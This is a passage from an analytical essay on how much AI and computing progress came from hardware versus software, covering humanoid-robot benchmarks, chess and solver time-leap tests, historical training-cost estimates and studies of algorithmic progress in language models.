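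Software made a large difference in this test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, scored 46.1 out of 100, counting partial successes. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 with the same robot body. All nine models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, though a separate controller kept it balanced. The controller matters because Anthropic found in July that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

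The models did much worse when they had to pick things up. In 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and they never got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, adds that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The simulated hand never breaks, but it has three fingers like the real one, so a poor hand design could explain some of the 39 failures. To find out, people could operate the simulated robot using the same hands and camera. If they could do the laundry, the models would be at fault.

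Google DeepMind's result from the same month comes from real hardware. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Apollo 2 robots running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model worked on production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. The robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car required, succeeding 96% of the time in this pilot.

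The 96% and the 61% are not comparable, because the factory robots did one job after weeks of extra training, while the language models attempted ten very different jobs after a few practice runs. But the factory result shows that current parts are good enough for at least one useful job, and in the simulation general-purpose software failed even though nothing could wear out. For simple handling work, versatile software therefore seems scarcer than adequate parts. DeepMind's head of robotics, Carolina Parada, said that developers have to choose between high accuracy at specific jobs and a wide range of abilities, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expected the last 4% to be difficult. One failure in 25 is a lot for a production line, and a success rate doesn't measure how many months a robot's hand will last.

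Results for an earlier DeepMind model suggest that when a robot performs poorly with a five-fingered hand, the limit may not be the hand's mechanics. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports July 2026 results for an Apollo with the same type of 22-movement hand. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The hand was strong and agile enough to turn a bulb, but screwing one in also requires lining up the threads, which depends on sensing and control, and perhaps on better touch sensors. By November, DeepMind was reporting success rates 30 to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task.

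Other tests also show improvement too fast for new parts to explain. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the odds that the best robot-control program will beat an older one, π0. These odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the year before. However, Playground sells evaluations of robot software, and such scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that GPT-6 Astra, which came first in another test, RoboDojo, did very well on tasks that required general knowledge and poorly on precise movements. Adding a couple more precision tasks could have moved it out of first place.

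The most obvious hardware limit on these language models is the computer that runs them. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs in a data centre, which delays every command. But better software can recover some of the lost time. In an experiment described by Laurente-Ticong, the firm Robocurve had GPT-6.2 Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, then gave it tools for changing the arms' speed and sending several commands at once. With the same model and arms, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10.

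## Running new software on old machines, and pricing new models on old hardware

Robot developers can keep the body fixed and change only the software. With computers, researchers can also keep the software fixed and change the hardware, because many old programs still run on new machines. A time-leap test runs new software on an old machine and old software on a new one. If the new software does well on the old machine, there was a hardware overhang.

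Trials are needed in both directions because programmers write for the computers they have. Running a new program on an old machine can understate how much software has improved, since the program may rely on speed or memory that the machine lacks. If an old program can't use eight processors or 64 gigabytes of memory, running it on a new machine understates how much the hardware has improved.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

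Chess suits this kind of test because programs and people are rated on the same scale, Elo. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2,850 in 1997, when he lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 chips made for chess.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how small a computer could have played chess at Kasparov's level with later software. He simulated old computers by having Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, play about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and some older programs. He recorded how far its rating fell at each speed and matched that speed to the computers of a particular year. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's level at roughly the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop computer from 1994.

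The programs available in 1994 were much weaker. According to AI Impacts, the best program on the Swedish rating list, which tests programs on ordinary computers, overtook the best human rating in 2006. Hippke estimated the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

A year later, he repeated the work in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish 8 on old processors, and moved the date from 1994 to 1997. The numbers he published fit the earlier date at least as well. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions a move at 22.5 seconds a move, the pace on which his starting rating was based. His table gives Stockfish a rating of 2,977 at that number of positions. He warns that the speeds he assigns to years before 2000 may be off by a factor of a few, so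 the method can't give a date much more precise than the mid-1990s.

Hippke also kept the memory constant while he cut the speed, and several readers objected to this. A chess program stores positions it has already analysed in a table, and modern programs use far more memory for this than old ones did. Stockfish's default is 128 megabytes, which was rare in a home computer of the time. But a slow computer analyses few positions, so it has little to store. At about ten bytes each, 140,000 positions take up 1.4 megabytes, and Hippke cites tests in which the size of the table changed the rating by only a few points. The objection is stronger for versions since 2020, which evaluate positions with a small neural network and may not fit on a 1997 computer.

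A more serious problem is that the hardware to run a program can exist long before the hardware needed to discover it. A programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish 8 but could hardly have written it. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of quick games and keep the ones that win, which takes far more computing power than a hobbyist had in 1994.

### Two matches instead of one

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a fuller test in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), with a prize of up to $10,000. In the first match, the old program runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter reduces the new program's computing power until the two play equally well. In the second, the new program runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter increases the old program's computing power until it catches up. The first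 match shows how much programmers have improved at the job the old program was written for. The second also includes the benefit of adapting to bigger computers.

For the second match, Hippke set Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was worse but not by how much. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he instead compared two versions closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while good desktop processors had become about 8 times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so by this measure software accounted for five-eighths of the gain. Part of the software gain also depended on computing, because Stockfish 13 contains a neural network that had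 to be trained.

Over a longer period, whether hardware or software contributed more depends on the standard of play. Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. From Hippke's later graphs, Christiano judged that Stockfish 8 could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computing power Fritz used, whereas computers had improved by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore did more than software to make 1995-level chess easier to achieve. For 2015-level chess, he concluded that software did more, because no practical amount of computing power would bring the old program up to that standard.

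Hippke's table helps explain the reversal. Doubling Stockfish's computing power adds 335 points at the slow end and 14 at the fast end. Once a program gains so little from a faster computer, any substantial improvement has to come from a better program.

### Logic solvers and planning software

A satisfiability solver takes a long list of true-or-false conditions and either finds a way to meet them all or proves that none exists. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran new solvers on a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and old solvers on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

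| Problems solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two tie exactly if a problem counts as solved when at least one solver in the group solved it. On that count, the old solvers on the old computer solved 87 problems, either improvement alone raised this to 124, and both together raised it to 198. Each improvement alone therefore added 37 problems, and another 37 needed both. Nobody can sensibly credit those last 37 to hardware or software alone, but an advocate of either could claim two-thirds of the total gain by including them.

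Individual solvers show both biases that make a one-way test unreliable. MapleSat won the 2019 solver competition and solved the most problems on the new computer, but it solved fewer than any other new solver on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it to modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and 76 on the new one, so a test with Grasp as the only old solver would have suggested that twenty years of hardware progress contributed almost nothing.

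The choice of old solvers depended partly on which ones had survived. One solver's source code disappeared when its author retired, and another would not run on any recent operating system.

Linear programming deals with planning problems, such as how much each factory should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Mixed-integer problems add choices that must be whole numbers, such as whether to open a warehouse, and are usually much harder. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, could do only part of a time-leap test, because no current solver would run on a computer from 2001. To measure the gain from hardware, they ran the same old software on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a modern desktop, which was about 20 times faster. They then ran old and new solvers on the modern desktop and found that the new ones were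 about 9 times faster on linear problems and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives total speedups of about 180 times for linear problems and 1,000 times for mixed-integer ones.

The figure of 50 covers only problems that the old solvers could finish. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems in the newest collection, there were 149 that no old solver could finish within a day on the modern desktop, while the new solvers typically needed under two minutes. There is no fair way to include these problems in an average. Koch and colleagues show that, if unfinished problems are counted as taking the full time allowed, the speed-up on this collection would be 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit.

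Most of the 149 problems needed better algorithms rather than a faster computer. Running the old solvers for 24 hours instead of two, which is roughly equivalent to using a computer 12 times faster, solved only 14 more problems. Memory was the obstacle for zib03, a huge linear problem published in 2008 that needed about 256 gigabytes. The person who solved it a year later had to keep part of the data on disk, and the calculation took 139 days. A later machine with plenty of memory and newer software solved it in 16.5 hours.

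### A digit reader from 1989

Neural networks bear more directly on what held AI back. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small pictures. Training took three days on LeCun's workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times. The original pictures seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy shrank similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, while the original misread 102.

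He then added methods that researchers had developed since, without giving the network any more pictures to learn from.

| Methods, each added to those above | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 1989 method | 82 |
| A modern way of scoring errors in training | 87 |
| A modern way of adjusting the weights | 72 |
| Shifting the pictures by up to a pixel, for variety | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |

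The errors fell by about 60%. Training took almost four times as long, and would have taken nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so for this task there was a hardware overhang, and some of the missing ideas were very simple. But Karpathy already knew which ideas were worth trying. A researcher in 1989 who needed 100 attempts of 12 days each would have kept one workstation busy for more than three years.

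Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. Other modern methods made little difference, and a miniature transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, did worse than LeCun's design. More data did help. With about seven times as many pictures, the old method made 54 errors and the modern methods made 24. He concluded that going much further would have taken a larger network, and so a bigger computer. Many later inventions mainly help large networks, so a rerun on a tiny one does not show their value, even though they may be the most important part of what researchers have learned.

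A transformer can learn on a 1970s minicomputer. In *ATTN/11*, dbrll trained one with 1,216 weights on a PDP-11, using 19.2 kilobytes of memory. It learned to reverse a row of eight digits, a task that Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) calls trivial for an ordinary program. Training took 5.5 minutes. dbrll estimates that the first version would have taken 6.5 hours, about 70 times as long. The later version used hand-chosen learning rates and was rewritten in assembly language with whole-number arithmetic. Anyone who runs modern software on an old computer without such work may underestimate what the computer can do by a similar factor.

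Memory limits are harder to overcome. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes running language models on a Pentium II with 128 megabytes of memory. A model with 15 million weights produced about one token, or word fragment, per second. A model with a billion weights would not fit in memory, and EXO Labs estimated that reading it from disk would take nearly two minutes per token. A 100-token answer would then take about three hours. Training a model requires far more computing than generating an answer.

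### Pricing a modern model in 1946 and 2012

Nobody can repeat a frontier training run on an old computer, but anyone can work out what the arithmetic would have cost. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) does this for 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of a recent frontier model. It starts with ENIAC, the electronic computer of the 1940s, which cost $487,000, performed about 500 operations a second and ran for nine years. ENIAC used 150 kilowatts, at about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The sum goes as follows:

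operations in nine years = 500 × 284 million seconds = 1.42 × 10^11

electricity = 150 × 78,900 hours × $0.02 = $237,000

cost of one ENIAC = $487,000 + $237,000 = $724,000

ENIACs needed = 10^26 / (1.42 × 10^11) = 7 × 10^14

total = 7 × 10^14 × $724,000 = $5.1 × 10^20

Prices have risen about 17-fold since then, so the total is about $9 × 10^21 in today's money, or some 70 million times the world's yearly output. Even if the assumptions were wrong by a factor of a thousand, nobody could have paid that much.

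MIT FutureTech puts the cost at $12 billion in 2012, using Titan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. For 2026, it assumes Nvidia H100 chips rented at $1.50 an hour and gets $105 million.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, priced the same 10^26 operations on the GTX 580, the gaming card that trained AlexNet, with a deadline of three months. A GTX 580 can do 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, or about 1.2 × 10^19 in 90 days, so eight million cards would be enough if they never had to wait for data. The simulator, which models the traffic between cards, gives 16 million. At $300 each they would have cost about $5 billion. (GPT-4 itself probably took about a fifth as much computing, or roughly $1 billion worth of cards.)

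That figure is a lower limit because it leaves out the computers that hold the cards, the cables, the buildings and the electricity. At full power, 16 million of these cards would draw about 4 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. An order that large would also have driven up the price of the cards. Some of the specifications are guesses.

The two estimates for 2012 look closer than they are because MIT FutureTech spreads the cost of each Titan over seven years. On its assumptions, 67 Titans would need all seven years to do the work. Finishing in three months would take nearly 1,900 Titans, at a purchase price of about $180 billion. Gaming cards seem to have been about 36 times cheaper, but much of that difference comes from the assumptions. MIT FutureTech assumes Titan does useful work a quarter of the time, compared with about half for the cards. It also uses Titan's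 speed for high-precision arithmetic, although Titan was about three times faster at the lower precision that neural networks need. After correcting for both, the cards are still about six times cheaper, partly because the price of a supercomputer includes everything besides its graphics chips.

### Correcting the growth figures

MIT FutureTech writes that the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from 1946 to 2012. Its own unrounded totals give 719 billion-fold, or 750 billion-fold if rounded totals are used, so the published number is a thousand times too large. Its figure of 114-fold for the fall from 2012 to 2026 is correct.

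The corrected numbers still make recent hardware progress look slower than it was, because they compare a 66-year period with a 14-year one. Computing became 1.5 times cheaper per year in the earlier period and 1.4 times cheaper per year in the later one. MIT FutureTech's statement that the last decade brought "minimal efficiency gains" does not fit its own estimates.

It also compares these price falls with the growth of "investment" in notable models, which it gives as 1.5 times a year up to 2012 and 4.3 times a year since. These can hardly be growth rates of spending. At 1.5 times a year, the cost of a one-dollar project in 1946 would have grown to over $400 billion by 2012, when AlexNet was trained on two $500 cards. The figures make much more sense as growth rates of training compute, which Epoch AI found grew about 1.5 times a year before 2010, doubling about every 20 months.

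If so, dividing the growth in compute by the fall in its price gives the growth in spending:

| | 1946–2012 | 2012–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute per model | 420 billion-fold | 740 million-fold |
| Fall in the price of compute | 719 billion-fold | 114-fold |
| Implied growth in spending per model | 0.6-fold | 6.5 million-fold |

The last figure is believable. If a $500 card lasts three years, using two cards for six days costs about $5.50, and 6.5 million times that is about $36 million.

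Several of MIT FutureTech's comparisons no longer hold after these corrections, including the claim that hardware efficiency grew almost 2,000 times more than investment before 2012, but the broad history does. Until 2012, cheaper hardware accounted for all the growth in compute, and spending on a typical model hardly changed. Since then, cheaper hardware has accounted for a little under a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and higher spending has accounted for the rest.

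MIT FutureTech goes further, calling hardware efficiency the binding constraint on AI over the last 70 years. The cost calculation cannot establish this, because it assumes that the data and methods were available. The historical argument is more useful. Claude Shannon was predicting English text from statistics in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt had an artificial neuron in 1957, and in 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers were keeping neural networks small. Their statement is good evidence because they made it without knowing what would happen next. MIT FutureTech also argues that faster computers would have brought the remaining ideas sooner, by showing researchers which directions worked. That seems likely, though we can't say how much sooner. In any case, nobody spent the $12 billion, although by 2012 a rich country or a very large company could have afforded it.

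### Why nobody trained GPT-2 in 2005

GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, is small enough that an older supercomputer could have trained it. The blogger dynomight picked BlueGene/L, a $290 million machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that reached 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second in late 2005. GPT-2 probably took around 10^21 operations:

training time = 10^21 / (2.8 × 10^14) = 3.6 million seconds = 41 days

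That assumes BlueGene/L ran at full speed. If it had done useful work a quarter of the time, as MIT FutureTech assumes for Titan, the run would have taken five and a half months. Estimates of GPT-2's training compute range from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 operations, so the run would have taken between 8 and 103 days at full speed.

Modern methods would have made it easier to train a model as good as GPT-2 on an old machine. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that he can now train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. If those chips work at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10^19 operations in three hours. BlueGene/L at full speed would have needed about a day and a half to perform that many.

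The computer therefore existed some 14 years before the model, but it is less clear that enough training data did. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, and Reddit opened only in June 2005. At least a few organisations had other text. By 2006, Google had counted the word sequences in about a trillion words from the web. Google's text and Livermore's computer might together have been enough, but no laboratory had both.

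Nobody had yet invented the transformer either, or the training techniques that keep such a large network stable. Finding them took many experiments, most of which failed, and the 41 days cover only the run that worked. A hundred full-size attempts would have taken BlueGene/L 11 years. In practice, researchers would have experimented on smaller networks, but they could not have known which results would hold up at a larger size.

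Livermore also had no reason to try, since it had bought the machine for work on nuclear weapons. dynomight compares this to ancient Rome, where nobody explored the Atlantic because the Romans saw nothing there worth having. If they had found a chest of gold labeled as coming from an island in the ocean, they might have learned to build better ships. In 2005 nobody knew whether a much larger language model would be any good, what it would cost or how long it would take. Cheaper computing gradually changed this by letting more people run small experiments, whose results attracted more researchers and money.

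Dynomight imagines survivors of a collapse who rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10^21 operations and a huge amount of text will produce a useful language model. He thinks they would build one sooner than we did, and he is probably right, because they could justify the expense before they had any results. For people without that knowledge, the price of a single successful run is a poor guide to when they would succeed, because they also had to be able to afford the failed runs.

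## Measurements of how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

The language models of 2023 used better methods and far more computing than those of 2012. A full time-leap test, like those on chess programs and logic solvers, would help separate the two effects, but nobody wants to spend millions of dollars training an obsolete design. The estimates therefore come from statistics on published models and from experiments on very small models.

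Both kinds of estimate use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method takes 10^20 operations to reach a certain score and a new method takes 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4. If another improvement has a gain of 3, the two together should cut the compute by a factor of 12. Multiplying the gains assumes that neither improvement affects the other and that each gain is the same for large and small amounts of compute. Experiments have since cast doubt on both assumptions.

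### An estimate from 231 language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the date, the number of weights, the amount of training text and the loss on a standard test. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. They fitted versions of this equation, in which N is the number of weights, D the amount of text and t the number of years since the start:

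loss = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

Bigger models and more text reduce the loss. Ho and colleagues count any further reduction as algorithmic progress, and measure it with a and b, the yearly rates at which the loss falls when size and text are held fixed. Their preferred version of the equation implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Pooling their ten best versions gave 7.8 months, and extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold.

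The estimate is very uncertain. The preferred version's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a gain of between 190 and 17 million times over nine years. Ho and colleagues also report never observing a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, between any two models in their data.

A more basic difficulty is that compute increased over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of better algorithms. Suppose each year's best model uses four times as much compute as the previous year's and scores 6 points higher. If quadrupling the compute is worth 4 points, algorithms supplied the other 2, which is equivalent to doubling the compute. If quadrupling is worth only 2 points, algorithms supplied 4, which is equivalent to multiplying the compute by 16. The scores would be identical in both cases.

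Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the regression did make this kind of mistake. Its estimate of the benefit from extra training text is much lower than estimates from controlled experiments, so it attributes too much of the progress to algorithms. He estimates, as a first pass, that the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. At a rate nine times slower, the whole gain would be about 3 instead of 22,000. Experiments on small models have directly measured a larger gain than that, so the true correction is probably smaller.

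Comparing models that differ in size but not in training method avoids much of this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, then uses families of such models from Meta's LLaMA series to estimate how capability rises with compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. But the estimate is fourfold with the LLaMA 2 family and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had to assume that an algorithmic improvement gives the same gain at every scale, because they had too little data to test this.

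### Undoing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced one component of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million weights) with an older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Gain |
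|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimiser (AdamW) in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which tells the network how far apart words are | 1.44 |
| A newer type of artificial neuron (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The changes together improved efficiency by less than the product of their separate gains. When the team put back the 2017 versions of four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before 2017, which reads text one fragment at a time and keeps a running summary. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and the measured gain was 7.9. The switch from the LSTM to the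 2017-style Transformer accounts for a factor of about six in both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the smaller changes.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. Undoing one change at a time therefore exaggerates what each change contributed. The measured figures depend somewhat on the method. Fitted curves give 1.33 and 7.9, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9, which are both still below the predictions.

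For improvements the team did not test, published estimates suggest a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3 for better training data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. Including these brings the small-model total to about 76, which is still roughly 290 times smaller than the regression estimate.

### An advantage that grows with the budget

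To see whether the missing gains appear at larger scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9 from each model's loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of that minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

The fitted curves show why the gap widens. With C for the number of training operations:

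Transformer: loss above the minimum = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss above the minimum = 39.7 / C^0.067

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. By contrast, the curves for the modern and the 2017-style Transformer are almost parallel, so the smaller changes between them give about the same gain at every scale tested.

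Results from real translation systems support the trend somewhat beyond the range of these experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from the original 2017 Transformer paper. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, about 23 times as many as the 3.3 × 10^18 needed for a Transformer at least as good. A larger Transformer matched a rival that took about 52 times as much compute to train. Gundlach and colleagues' curves give a gain of 77 at 2017 levels of compute, which is somewhat high but far closer to the translation results than the factor of 8 they measured on their smallest models.

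### Rebuilding the total

Developers also learned to divide a compute budget better between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. Two years later the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. With 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, and following it would match the Kaplan model's result with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also depends on scale, since the two rules give similar results on the small budgets that Kaplan's team studied.

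Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to the 2023 budget and multiplied the gains. Shares of a product make sense only in logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
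| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the reconstructed gain, as Gundlach and colleagues report. The remaining factor of 2.6 combines the measured 1.33 with the published factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs.

They calculate that the earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times their own 3,360. But they treat the 22,000 as covering 2012–2023, whereas Ho and colleagues counted from 2014. At one halving every eight months, the longer period would give more than 90,000, or about 27 times 3,360. Better data could explain part of this gap. The regression cannot separate the effect of algorithms that learn more from the same text from the effect of better text, so its estimate of algorithmic progress includes some progress in data.

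At the usual six operations per weight per token, the team's largest Transformer, with 29 million weights, took about 2 × 10^17 operations. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so the extrapolation is very long. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a less favourable way of fixing the curves, it ranged from 17 to over two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the estimate of their share is much more reliable than the estimate of the total.

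LSTMs may also do better at scale than these curves suggest, since researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers and have published little on scaling up LSTMs. Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because his team extrapolated from models that were too small, and this extrapolation could be wrong for the same reason.

### Why fixed shares mislead

Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement in language models to more compute and data, and 5–40% to algorithms. If the best algorithms give large gains only at scale, no split of this kind can be right in general. Suppose, in round numbers close to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, that an LSTM needs 10 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 operations, and 1,000 times as much to match one trained with 10^22. A laboratory that moves from an LSTM on the smaller budget to a Transformer on the larger one gets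 a result that an LSTM could match only with 10^25 operations, so the total improvement is equivalent to multiplying the LSTM's compute by 10^9.

If the laboratory changes its algorithm first, the algorithm contributes a factor of 10 and the computers contribute 10^8. If it buys the computers first, the algorithm contributes 1,000 and the computers 10^6. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithm's share is one-ninth in the first case and one-third in the second. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value, a standard method that averages over the possible orders. This divides credit fairly, but it does not predict what would have happened without one of the inputs. The same difficulty arose with the logic solvers, where 37 problems needed both the new program and the new computer.

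Hardware can therefore delay the gains from algorithms too, which matters for dating advances. Someone who had invented the Transformer but could run only 10^16 operations would have got a small part of its eventual benefit. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at this scale, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance every two years) would bring.

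Increasing compute can even look like steady algorithmic progress when the algorithm hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year on a growing budget. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The 63% growth depends on the rising budget, so a forecaster who extends it into a period of flat budgets would be predicting progress that would require new algorithms.

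Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. If compute stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until their quality reaches 100. Capability then stays at 10,000 however much the algorithms improve.

But they also offer an explanation of Gundlach and colleagues' result in which hardware matters less. Laboratories expected their budgets to grow, so they looked for algorithms that work well with large budgets. If compute had stopped growing, researchers would have had more reason to improve small training runs, as many university groups already do. The historical pattern reflects the algorithms people found while compute was growing, so it may understate what they could have found otherwise. The strength of this effect is unknown because we can't observe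 what would have happened without that growth.

### The compute needed to find an algorithm

Discovering an algorithm may take little compute even if the algorithm needs a great deal to be useful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on machines with eight graphics chips each. Eight H100 chips could now do the same computation in under four hours.

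Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight H100s. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training across a large cluster, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware several times as powerful as eight H100s.

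Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year. If the trend continues, the median in 2028 will be 10^24 operations, which would put many innovations beyond the reach of a small group.

Barnett's figures can be too low or too high. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, the earlier research that an idea builds on and the later work that confirms it on large models, so the real amount of compute used was higher. But researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use them sparingly, and some could have managed with fewer. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer.

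Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the Transformer can be used to guess roughly whether hardware delayed the Transformer. Extended downwards, the curves cross at around 10^13 operations, below which the LSTM would be better. AlexNet's two graphics cards could perform up to 1.6 × 10^18 operations in their six days of training. On that basis, a researcher in 2012 already had enough compute to see that a Transformer was much better than an LSTM. Researchers still lacked the design and supporting methods such as layer normalisation, which dates from 2016. Cheaper computing may have helped people find these sooner, but the hardware for a convincing demonstration existed about five years before the Transformer did.

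Other ideas would be easier to miss on a small budget. Sanderson and colleagues tested several improvements on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights:

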